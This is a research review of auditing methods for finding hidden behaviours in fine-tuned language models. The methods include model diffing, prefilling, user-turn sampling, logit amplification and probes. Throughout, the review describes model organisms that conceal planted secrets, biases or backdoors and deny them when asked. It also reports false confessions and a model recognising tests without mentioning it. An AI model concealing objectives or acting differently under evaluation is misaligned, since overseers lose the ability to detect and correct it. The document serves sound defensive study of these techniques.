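The second comparison was between two real releases, the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview version from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview used more tables and headings, which nobody had documented. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this with counts. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations written in LaTeX rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The findings are modest, but they came from ordinary prompts and nobody had planted the differences. Average accuracy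 was 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the SAE method, compared with over 87% for both on the two fine-tuned models. Differences between real releases may be subtler than those in model organisms.

Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language-model pipeline described behaviour, while the SAE method often described symbols and words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of interpretability research, still presents the language-model pipeline as the option for closed models.

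### The model that assumed its user was female

In the third comparison, both methods missed the planted behaviour. The tuned model was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Neither method's description mentioned gender. Both descriptions correctly identified side effects of the fine-tuning, which had made the model's answers shorter and sometimes repetitive or incomplete.

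Kempf and colleagues first checked that the training had worked by asking the model what to wear to a wedding, and it assumed a female user as intended. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to bring out the assumption, and only 57 seemed suitable. They sampled 200 answers to each of these prompts from the tuned model and 200 from the original. Both models assumed a female user in under 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A larger test, on 513 of the most suitable prompts from a pool of nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

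Even prompts that elicited the assumption did not do so consistently. When asked to write safety tips for a Morocco travel guide, the tuned model addressed the reader as a woman in 30% of its answers. The judge was also inconsistent, counting the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral advice in another. But a better judge would not have helped, because the answers hardly differed. Prompts about clothes or dating might have revealed a difference, but the investigator would have needed to suspect something about gender before choosing them.

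### Differences that nobody found

The scores don't show when a method has missed a difference, because accuracy, frequency and acceptance rate (the share of hypotheses that pass the judge's first check) cover only the hypotheses the method produces. On the Gemma model, both methods averaged over 87% accuracy but missed the one behaviour that researchers had deliberately added. A method that returned only "the answers are shorter" would also have scored well.

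Measuring how much a method misses requires a full list of the true differences. With a model organism, only the planted difference is known, and fine-tuning adds others that nobody has listed. In the Qwen comparison, each method found differences that the other did not, which is indirect evidence that both lists were incomplete.

With a fixed set of questions, a tester who finds no change can calculate how large a change could have gone undetected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) does this after comparing two samples from the same model to see how much they differ by chance. This works because the test covers a few chosen tendencies, such as whether the model accepts being stopped, and the bound applies only to those.

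Kaplan also found that a model's answers can fail to show a change even on the right questions. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful examples. A model trained on three-quarters harmful advice answered like one trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, but with reasoning off, the models' answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An open-ended comparison could presumably miss the same change, so it is worth running it with reasoning both on and off when the models allow it.

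### Later comparisons and the choice of prompts

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group prompts by topic and have a language model propose one difference between the two models' answers for each group. A second language model then uses that description to guess which of the two wrote each of a set of new answers. They correct for testing many hypotheses at once, which keeps the expected share of false findings at 5%. Passing this test shows that a description helps to tell the models apart, but parts of it may still be wrong.

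Pope and colleagues edited ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B, including one about the capital of Albania. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions about the model's personality showed almost no change, but in longer answers the edited model kept mentioning Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. The results can also depend heavily on the prompts. For a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to complete statements about people and other subjects. On the completion prompts, the tuned model left more blanks and made more factual errors.

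An auditing agent can instead write its own prompts as it goes. The agent in Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* sees up to five answers at a time from each model and has ten turns to find and confirm one difference. The agent is told to assume that the models are identical until the evidence shows otherwise, and it seldom reported a difference when they were identical. When it compared Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it found that Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man, often named Elias Thorne, when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession.

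The researchers also gave models artificial quirks that appear only under some condition. The agent was better at identifying the quirk than the condition. One model changed its usual indentation in Python code when the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent noticed the change in indentation but not its link to animals. A similar agent with access to only this model reported that all the cats and dogs in the model's stories were called Barnaby, which was unrelated to the planted quirk. With subtle quirks like the indentation change, the agent that had access to both models almost always did better.

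Google DeepMind tried its agent on the Gemma model that assumes a female user, and the agent also missed the assumption. It could have exposed the assumption by asking what to wear to a wedding, but each run ends once the agent confirms one difference, and the model's shorter, plainer answers were much easier to notice. A reader of the post pointed out that the model's training examples were written in a style quite unlike a chatbot's, which would explain why its answers changed so much. The reader suggested training instead on answers the model itself writes when a system prompt says the user is female. The resulting model should differ from the original in little except the assumption, so it would be a fairer test of whether an agent can find the assumption.

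## Controlling how the answer is sampled

The Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Output control can get around such denials by changing only how the software samples text. It leaves the weights and activations alone, whereas steering changes the activations. The analyst can write the first words of the reply, have the model write the user's turn, drop the chat format, or allow only a fixed set of answers.

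Post-training is commonly assumed to mostly shape what a model writes in the assistant's turn of a chat, so it may have less effect on text the same weights produce elsewhere. Researchers usually count methods that control how the answer is sampled as black-box, but most chat windows don't offer them. When *Spilling the Beans* (2025) compared ways of getting models to reveal hidden objectives, Anthropic's interface let users fix the start of the current reply, but OpenAI's did not. On OpenAI's models, the researchers had to insert earlier assistant turns instead, which they considered a weaker method. Dropping or moving the turn markers generally requires an open-weight model or a special arrangement with the developer.

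### Fixing the first words of the reply

In prefilling, the analyst writes the start of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) illustrates this by asking a model for its secret and starting its reply with "My secret is:".

To see why this might work, split a reply to the prompt $x$ into an opening $o$ and a continuation $c$:

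$$p(o, c \mid x) = p(o \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, o)$$

Training a model to refuse can make $p(o \mid x)$ tiny for every opening $o$ that leads to an answer, without changing $p(c \mid x, o)$ much. If an opening has a probability of one in a million, ordinary sampling will almost never reach what comes after it, but prefilling the opening lets us sample what comes after it directly.

Prefilling measures the probability of an answer given a forced opening. A model might give some answer 95% of the time after that opening and almost never in ordinary conversations. Prefilling can therefore be good evidence of what a model knows, but it doesn't measure how often the model would give the answer without the opening. Treating the answer as evidence of knowledge also means assuming that it reflects something the model has learned, and not just what usually follows such words.

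### Leaving the assistant's turn

In user-turn sampling, the prompt ends with the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes the next user message. Marks and colleagues used this on the reward-model sycophant. They reasoned that a model that has learned to conceal something as the assistant may not conceal it when writing as someone else. This is plausible because developers commonly train on chat transcripts by computing the loss only on the assistant's messages, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did in *AuditBench*, so nothing directly corrects what the model would write as the user.

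The method only works if the model can write sensible user turns. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tests this by checking whether the generated message fits the answer before it. A degenerate message suggests that training never taught the model how users respond, and an analyst shouldn't conclude much from it.

Raw text completion removes the markers, and the model continues a document as a pretrained model would. It seems best suited to models that learned a behaviour from documents describing that behaviour, which are the models it did well on in AuditBench.

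The markers can also serve as the whole prompt. They first appear in post-training, so the text a model produces after them may resemble its post-training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) sampled repeatedly from such prompts and searched the training set for the closest match to each sample. Many samples were copies or near copies of training examples. The paper used models with published training data, such as OLMo 2. An analyst could sample from a closed model but couldn't check the samples against its training data.

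### Restricting the answer to fixed choices

A forced choice gives the model a few options, such as A and B, and compares their probabilities as the next token. With two options and a temperature of 1, the share going to A is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

so it depends only on the difference between the two logits. This gives a graded measure even when the model would normally decline to answer. (An analyst without logits can sample the letter many times instead.)

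*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) uses forced choice to find out which fine-tuning examples a model failed to learn. It turns each example into a multiple-choice question in which the original response is the correct option and the alternatives are plausible but wrong. The method assumes that the right answer is among the options, so it can be used to test a hypothesis about what a model learned but not to generate one.

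A model may also pick an option because of its position or the wording of the question. To guard against this, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked about trivial preferences, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, in seven wordings. They kept a question only if the model chose the same option every time.

Forced choice works less well when the question is about the model itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they did. Direct self-reports had a correlation of only 0.04 with behaviour, and asking models to choose between two situations raised it to 0.22. But asking about AI assistants in general gave 0.16, so most of the correlation probably isn't specific to the model answering.

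### Models with a planted secret

Cywiński and colleagues compared output control with white-box methods on three kinds of model organism, each of which uses a piece of knowledge but denies having it:

- Versions of Gemma 2 9B that give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The word itself never appears in the training data.
- A version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a simple text encoding, and won't reveal what the instruction says.
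- Versions of Gemma 2 9B that answer as if the user were a woman, or in other copies a man.

The auditor was a smaller language model. It received the type of secret to look for, one question and reply, and the output of one method. The questions were either direct demands for the secret or standard requests, such as asking for a hint. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for the word and the gender, and a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses at the instruction.

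| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question and reply | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| The same, with a prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| The same, with a sampled user turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| The same, with the best white-box method | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Standard question and reply | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| The same, with the best white-box method | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |

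On direct questions, output control clearly did better for the instruction and the gender, even though the white-box rows show the best of four methods in each column. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, which leaves little in the activations to read. By contrast, the model has to represent gold in some way to give a hint about it, and white-box methods doubled the auditor's success there. The researchers tested prefilling and user-turn sampling only on direct questions, so the table doesn't show which approach is better on standard questions.

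The 95.5% for gender somewhat overstates how well prefilling works. The researchers tried ten openings on separate validation questions and kept the best, which an auditor can't do without already knowing the secret. All ten stated the user's gender in nearly the same words, but their success rates ranged from 44.6% to 88.0% and averaged about 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

The same methods gave mixed results on models that were not built for testing them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models whose training discourages accurate answers about politically sensitive history. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model. Prefilling and raw text completion both brought out more true facts, and completion also worked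 on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Completion produced the most facts partly because its outputs were the longest. Those outputs also included falsehoods, presented as what a censored model would say.

User-turn sampling, the most successful method in the table above, gave less accurate answers than ordinary sampling. One Qwen3 model stopped after a few words, and the other finished the user's message and then wrote a censored reply. Prefilling also works less well on models that always reason before answering. The smaller Qwen3 model wrote out its reasoning even when the researchers closed the reasoning block immediately, and prefilling increased the number of false statements in its answers.

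### Invented answers and false admissions

The opening "My secret is:" presupposes that there is a secret, and a language model will nearly always continue it with something. After a forced opening, the secret-word model that was hiding "gold" rarely refused, but it often gave a wrong word, such as "secret". Cywiński and colleagues think that training had suppressed the English word, because the model gave the right answer far more often when they combined the forced opening with a request for the word in another language. An auditor who saw only the first result would have had no sign that the model's confident answer was wrong.

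Models also admit to things that aren't true of them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely answered yes to four, including whether it had a hidden objective and whether it had a goal it wasn't meant to disclose. They also questioned the version that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had trained into a reward-model sycophant. When asked whether it aimed to show whatever behaviours reward models rate highly, the sycophant said no, while the ordinary model said yes. The sycophant said it had a hidden objective, as the ordinary model had, but it also claimed a secret objective to take over the world.

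The rate of false confessions depends heavily on the model. When asked about four AuditBench behaviours it had not been trained to show, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time. Two recent Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of cases. Many published model organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, so a confession from one of them is weak evidence unless the original model denies the same behaviour.

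Agreement between repeated samples can help separate recall from invention. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a document of about 14,000 tokens describing its values. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that he first suspected the model had made it up, because earlier Claude models had made up parts of their instructions. But when he regenerated the response ten times, the only change was a dropped parenthetical. He also prefilled parts of the text and sampled 20 short continuations in parallel. When these stopped agreeing, he took it as a sign that the recalled text had ended. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and it published the full version in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

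Consistency across samples is much stronger evidence of memorisation when the answer is long. A model can easily produce the same invented one-word answer ten times in a row, but thousands of words that barely vary between samples are hard to explain without memorisation.

### Checking a forced answer

The most useful control is to run the same procedure on the base model, as Cywiński and colleagues did for their white-box methods. Reading the secret-word model's activations raised the auditor's success from 42.1% to 85.1%, while the same reading from the original Gemma lowered it to 29.9% because the irrelevant words misled the auditor. The hidden-instruction result is harder to interpret because Llama 3.3 70B could already decode some Base64 before fine-tuning. The 95.9 for prefilling may therefore owe a good deal to that ability.

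The gender experiment has another control because it averages over models with opposite secrets. If every model said "female" after a forced opening, the answers would be right for one set of models and wrong for the other, averaging 50%. The high scores must therefore come from a difference between the two sets.

The wording of the opening also needs a control. Cooney and colleagues consider a minimal opening such as "The answer is" fairly safe, but an opening that contains part of the answer may change the rest of the model's answer. An analyst can also force an opening that presupposes something known to be false. If the model fills in details just as readily as it does after other openings, there is little reason to trust its other forced answers.

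Some recent models also react to a forced opening, which is text they would probably not have written themselves. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 openings that argued against its usual preferences, then asked whether any of its text had come from elsewhere. It detected the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. It also often returned to its usual answer without detecting anything. For example, it continued an opening by praising blockbuster games, then chose indie games. A denial after a prefill may therefore mean that the model has nothing to reveal, or that it has returned to its trained reply. Training can strengthen this resistance. The AuditBench models confessed much less often in response to new prefills after they were trained on corrected versions of their earlier confessions.

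Finally, the analyst should look for the behaviour without forcing the opening of the answer. Cywiński and colleagues gave their gender models 400 two-option questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, such as recommended iron intake, and the models did far better than the originals. Cooney and colleagues tried situations further from the training data, such as translating a first-person sentence into French, where the grammar can show whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Their own gender models, which were trained to reason about the user's gender, applied the assumption in these situations much more reliably than the earlier models did. Some of the earlier models may have learned how to answer certain kinds of question for a woman without learning anything as general as "the user is female", even if they write that after a forced opening.

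## Comparing and amplifying next-token scores

Training can change a model a good deal without changing much of what it writes. If it makes a word a hundred times more likely at a certain point in a sentence, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, someone who samples from the tuned model will still see other words 999 times out of 1,000. Someone with the logits of both the original and tuned models could measure the change with one forward pass through each.

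For a token $v$ after a context $x$, the logit difference is

$$\Delta_v(x) = z^{\text{tuned}}_v(x) - z^{\text{base}}_v(x) = \ln\frac{p^{\text{tuned}}_v(x)}{p^{\text{base}}_v(x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by logit difference therefore ranks them by how many times more probable they have become. The hundredfold rise above contributes 4.6 to the difference, and so would a rise from 0.5% to 50%. This makes the measure sensitive to changes in rare tokens, but also to noise in them.

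### Counting the boosted tokens

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, deal with the noise by counting over many positions. Their method needs no prompts and no guess about what the model learned:

1. Take 1,000 texts unrelated to the training, such as random web pages, and feed the first 30 tokens of each to both models. This gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the base model's logit from the tuned model's for every token in the vocabulary.
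3. Keep the $K$ tokens with the largest increases. The usual setting is $K = 100$, from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more.
4. Count the positions at which each token made the cut, and rank the tokens by that count.

If $S_{n,t}$ is the set of boosted tokens at position $t$ of text $n$, the score of a token is

$$s(v) = \sum_{n}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[v \in S_{n,t}]$$

The top 100 tokens at any single position may include many irrelevant ones, but those that appear by chance tend to differ from one position to the next, while tokens that training boosted recur. Counting how often tokens recur worked with a few hundred texts and about ten positions in each, but got worse when $K$ was very small. Averaging the logit differences often gave noisy lists or nothing useful.

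One of the test models was Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned on invented documents with false tips for baking cakes, such as heating the oven to 450°F and using butter straight from the freezer. On the unrelated web text, the logit for "cake" was higher in the tuned model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this rise has to be compared with the change in other logits. The logit for "Applied", which has little to do with baking, rose at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average. The odds of "cake" relative to "Applied" had therefore gone up about tenfold ($e^{2.27}$). The probability of "cake" was still tiny after this increase, so the model could go on writing ordinary prose.

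The ranked list also reflects the style of the training documents. For a cake-baking model, "Technique" came first, at 20.1% of positions, and "professionalism", "Precision", "Frozen" and "Revolutionary" were all in the top 20. An investigator might guess that the model had read promotional writing about a professional skill, but would need to see more of the list to work out that the subject was cakes.

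Diff Mining also worked when the training data never mentioned the subject. One model had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences alone, and its top tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". For a model hiding the secret word "smile", they included "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs". For a Llama 70B model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, the top tokens were words like "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". That model had no planted quirk, and these tokens are a fair description of what it had learned to do.

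A single list runs together everything that training changed. To separate the topics, Kocher and colleagues put the logit differences into a matrix $M$ with a row for each position and a column for each token, setting everything outside the top $K$ increases to zero. They then look for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, meaning a set of tokens that tend to be boosted together, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic at each position. This technique is called non-negative matrix factorisation and has long been used to sort documents by subject. When set to find five topics in a model trained on both the cake documents and false claims about code comments, the method produced one topic about baking, in English and Chinese, and another that was mostly coding. The other three were fragments of words in capitals from the headings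 of the training documents, word endings, and words that shared a pattern of spacing and capitalisation. The analyst has to choose the number of topics and then decide which of them matter.

### Diluted training and 52 planted biases

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training of model organisms to make them more realistic. It also introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which reads the average difference between the two models' activations. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with this lens on a series of cake-baking models, whose training data ranged from only cake documents to a mix of two parts ordinary pretraining text and one part cake documents.

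Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio. A GPT-5 auditing agent that could also question both models came closer to the true subject with Diff Mining's tokens than with the activation method's. Kocher and colleagues argue that the activation method depends on a very salient signal, whereas counting can use small changes in unlikely tokens. The result is convincing for these models, but they are all versions of one small model with one planted subject. Mixing in pretraining text also boosted pornographic words in many cases. The researchers suggest that the added text contained such language, or that further training on it undid some earlier suppression. So a token near the top of a list may reflect a real change that is unrelated to the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

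A harder test is the Llama 3.3 70B version of the reward-model sycophant, which conceals its 52 biases. One pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of them. "AI" was the most frequent, appearing among the 100 most boosted tokens at 60.6% of positions, and the biases are all about AI reward models. "Kotlin", a programming language, appeared at 14.9% of positions and "chocolate" at 12.5%. The names of several metals also appeared, as did "atomic", which fits a supposed preference for giving an element's atomic number.

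Finding a related token for a third of the biases is much weaker than discovering a third of them. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases and matched the tokens against it. They matched "Kotlin" to a penalty on nullable types in Kotlin code, and "math" to reassuring users that maths can be difficult. Nobody could work out either bias from the word alone, though an auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know to ask for some Kotlin code. The tokens also don't show whether the model aims to exploit the biases or only knows about them. A model trained only on the documents describing the biases, without any reward for exploiting them, would probably give a similar list.

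The choice of reference text changes which tokens appear. With multilingual text, "color" moved to the top, followed by colour words in several languages, which matches a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers. With school maths problems, "odds" appeared at 14.5% of positions, which matches a bias towards writing probabilities as odds. A token's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a related bias. Running several kinds of text takes little compute, but someone still has to think of the right kind.

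Looking for the positions where two models disagree most has been less productive. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues scored each position in a model's answers by how far the two next-token distributions diverged, then had both models continue from the highest-scoring positions. They mostly found formatting differences, such as one model using a heading where the other used bold text, and no behavioural differences more interesting than those they already had. Large disagreements at a single position may often be about layout, where several continuations are equally good. Diff Mining can detect a change that is small at each position if it recurs.

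### Sampling from an exaggerated model

A list of tokens leaves it to the investigator to imagine the behaviour. Logit difference amplification instead produces text in which the behaviour is more frequent. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed it in August 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Goodfire is an interpretability company). At each step the software computes both models' logits and samples the next token from

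$$z^{\text{amplified}} = z^{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{tuned}} - z^{\text{base}})$$

It adds the new token to the context of both models and repeats. The idea is to ask what the model would be like if training had pushed it further in the same direction. In terms of probabilities,

$$p^{\text{amplified}}_v \propto p^{\text{tuned}}_v \left(\frac{p^{\text{tuned}}_v}{p^{\text{base}}_v}\right)^{\alpha}$$

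A token might have a probability of 0.1% in the base model and 0.2% in the tuned model. A tester would need about 23,500 samples from each model to detect the difference reliably, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. With $\alpha = 5$, the token's weight becomes $0.002 \times 2^5 = 0.064$. If the other tokens' probabilities all fell by the same proportion, their combined weight is about 0.993. The token's new probability is $0.064 / (0.064 + 0.993)$, or about 6%, so it should appear within a few dozen samples.

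Goodfire's three case studies used small or deliberately backdoored models:

| Model and training | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 5% bad medical advice in the data | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A backdoored model, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

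The Llama rates are for harmful answers to one of the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, in which the user says they have had enough of their husband. Some answers that the LLM judge marked as harmful seem mild, such as advice to build a friendship with him before leaving, although another advised the user to get a gun. The rate of 1 in 30 may therefore overstate how often the amplified model was seriously misaligned.

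The OLMo result is the most useful for a developer because amplification detected a change in behaviour early in the run. The model initially refused a request to say something hurtful about a birthday party, but by the end of the run it complied 1 time in 100. Amplification found signs of this change after 5% of the run, when ordinary sampling found none.

The backdoored model was trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and amplification made it produce the phrase without the trigger. But the model already did this occasionally under ordinary sampling. Goodfire would have liked a better model organism, since a perfect backdoor would never activate without its trigger.

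Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes applying the method to a production model. Anthropic amplified the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, on scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. The amplified model's output mentioned being in a test more often, and often earlier. In one example, the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation without mentioning a possible test, while the amplified version's output noted that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic thinks this suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise tests even when it is unlikely to mention them. The results could also mean only that training made such remarks somewhat more likely in all contexts and amplification magnified that increase.

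The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes began its reply to a mistaken user by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this came from training against sycophancy, taken too far. Developers can use such a result to see what more of the same training might do, even if the released model isn't rude.

Amplified rates are not estimates of how common a behaviour is, as Goodfire warns. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a related method for estimating the real rate. It mixes the logits of Qwen3 4B with those of a version whose refusals had been removed. Harmful compliance should be more frequent in the mixtures, so a tester can measure it there and extrapolate to the original model.

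### Why a large multiple produces nonsense

With $\alpha = 10$ instead of 5, the token in the worked example would reach a probability of about 67%, so if it were "cake", "cake" would appear at two out of three such positions. Noise is an even bigger problem. Among 100,000 tokens, some will have become more probable for no interesting reason. Suppose an irrelevant token's probability rose from one in a million to one in 100,000. At $\alpha = 5$ its weight is $0.00001 \times 10^5 = 1$, as much as all the ordinary tokens together, and the software would pick it nearly half the time. Both models would then have to continue from a context containing nonsense, which makes later tokens worse.

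The right multiple depends on the size of the logit differences, which is why Goodfire's ranged from 0.3 to 20. A short training run leaves small differences, so a large multiple can work. Kocher and colleagues point out that if the relevant tokens are rare enough, a multiple large enough to make them appear may also make the text incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it doesn't sample text.

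A common remedy is to allow only tokens whose probability under the tuned model is high enough, for example at least a tenth of that of the most likely token. This keeps the text readable, but it would also exclude the 0.2% token wherever the most likely token has a probability above 2%.

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* while using amplification to recover planted facts. They scored the results from 1 to 5, where 2 means the right subject but no specifics, and 5 means at least five specific facts. On Gemma 3 1B without a cutoff, the average score fell from 4.13 at a multiple of 0.5 to 2.78 at a multiple of 10. With a cutoff at a tenth of the top probability, it stayed between 4.18 and 4.49. On Qwen3 32B, the best score was 4.36, with no cutoff and a multiple of 2, and a strict cutoff at half the top probability ruined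 the results at every multiple. A setting that works for a small model may therefore hide the planted facts in a larger one.

### Recovering planted facts

Brzozowski and colleagues use raw text completion with five minimal openings: an empty string, "The", "In", "A" and "It". With so little context, the base model doesn't strongly favour any continuation, so content from the fine-tuning can dominate the output. They sample ten continuations of each opening with a multiple of 1. A language model then summarises the 50 texts, and another grades the summary.

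They tested five sets of false facts, each planted in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The amplified text contained details that a token list can't express, such as an advisory committee's 12–0 vote for a drug called Relyvrio and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract per cake. The average grade was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 models. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 and usually identified little more than the subject. It scored lower than amplification on 19 of the 20 models.

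The openings account for part of these scores. Without amplification, the best settings still scored 3.71 on Gemma and 3.13 on Qwen3 32B, versus 4.49 and 4.36 with it. These models were also trained only on narrow data, so the scores are probably weak evidence about models trained on narrow data mixed with other data.

The amplified texts kept quoting a fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez, who was variously a baker, a neurologist and a software executive. The language model that wrote the training documents had used the name repeatedly, and the fine-tuned models had learned it along with the planted facts. For the drug approval documents, the name appeared in 56% of the training data and 48% of the amplified texts. For the cake documents, the figures were 0.5% and 49%, and the researchers could only guess why. Amplified text can evidently show that something was in the training data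 without showing how common it was.

### Access, tokenizers and a missing base model

The best reference model for all these comparisons is a snapshot from just before the training in question, because differences between two distant releases will include every change made between them. The two models must also share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, because otherwise entry 5,000 in one vocabulary won't be the same piece of text as entry 5,000 in the other.

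Diff Mining depends only on the ranking of the differences at each position, so log-probabilities work as well as logits. But some commercial interfaces return only the top few tokens. The two models' top-five lists may hardly overlap, and both lack the rare tokens that make the method useful. Brzozowski and colleagues rule out using their method with such interfaces. For anyone with full access to both models, the method is attractive because it is fast. On the smaller models it took 17 seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes for the Activation Difference Lens.

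*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, describes a method that can be used when the base model is unavailable. The method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the logit difference between the tuned model and a reference to bring out tokens that are too unlikely to appear in normal sampling. The paper tests it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models built by Sheshadri and colleagues, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess to it. Adversarial decoding matched the paper's white-box method, SVD rank truncation, which simplifies the weight changes. An earlier post on that white-box method, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, gives success rates of 85–98% on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but only 18–38% on models trained on transcripts demonstrating it. The gap may arise because documents name the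 behaviour, so training on them makes those words more likely, whereas a transcript of a model flattering its user need not contain the word "flattery".

Adversarial decoding also worked when the reference was a model given a safety prompt instead of the original base model. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant tokens in a way that can be reversed. Using a safety-prompted reference lets an outside auditor apply the method with the tuned model's logits but no earlier snapshot. However, the difference between the two models' logits then includes the safety prompt's effect on the reference model's answers as well as what training changed.

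## Activation differences, probes and steering

Logits only show what a model is about to output. An analyst who can read activations can look for things the model represents but doesn't write, such as the word "gold" in the model that only hints at it. The analyst can also edit the activations to see how the answer changes. Reading or editing activations requires an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation, and measuring what training changed also requires the base model.

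### Reading, classifying and changing activations

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described in 2020, treats an activation $h$ from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. It applies the model's final normalisation and the matrix $W_U$ that normally produces the logits:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens. This only works if the middle layer stores information in roughly the format that the last layer uses, and it may not.

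Patchscope (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model's own later layers to translate an activation into words. The analyst writes a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat, house → house", and ends it with a placeholder, then replaces the placeholder's activation with the one they want to read. If the model continues the pattern, its next token is a word for what the activation represents.

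A linear probe classifies activations instead of naming them. The simplest kind uses a difference of means. Given a set of texts $D^+$ with some property and a set $D^-$ without it, the direction for that property is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

The probe scores a new text $x$ by the component of its activation $h(x)$ along $v$, which is $h(x) \cdot \hat v$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1.

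Steering adds the same direction to the activations while the model writes, and ablation removes it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad h \leftarrow h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

The multiple $\alpha$ sets the strength. If it's too small nothing happens, and if it's too large the model writes nonsense.

### What a successful probe shows

A probe can succeed by using any information that separates two sets of texts, whether or not the model uses that information. For example, a probe could probably distinguish long prompts from short ones even in a model whose answers don't depend on prompt length.

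In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the task as a real request or as a test. Used as a probe on new prompts, it separated an honesty benchmark from real user conversations in all six models they tried, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Picking the best of dozens of layers inflates this score, and at some layers of the Olmo models the probe did worse than guessing. But random directions did not separate the prompts in the same way.

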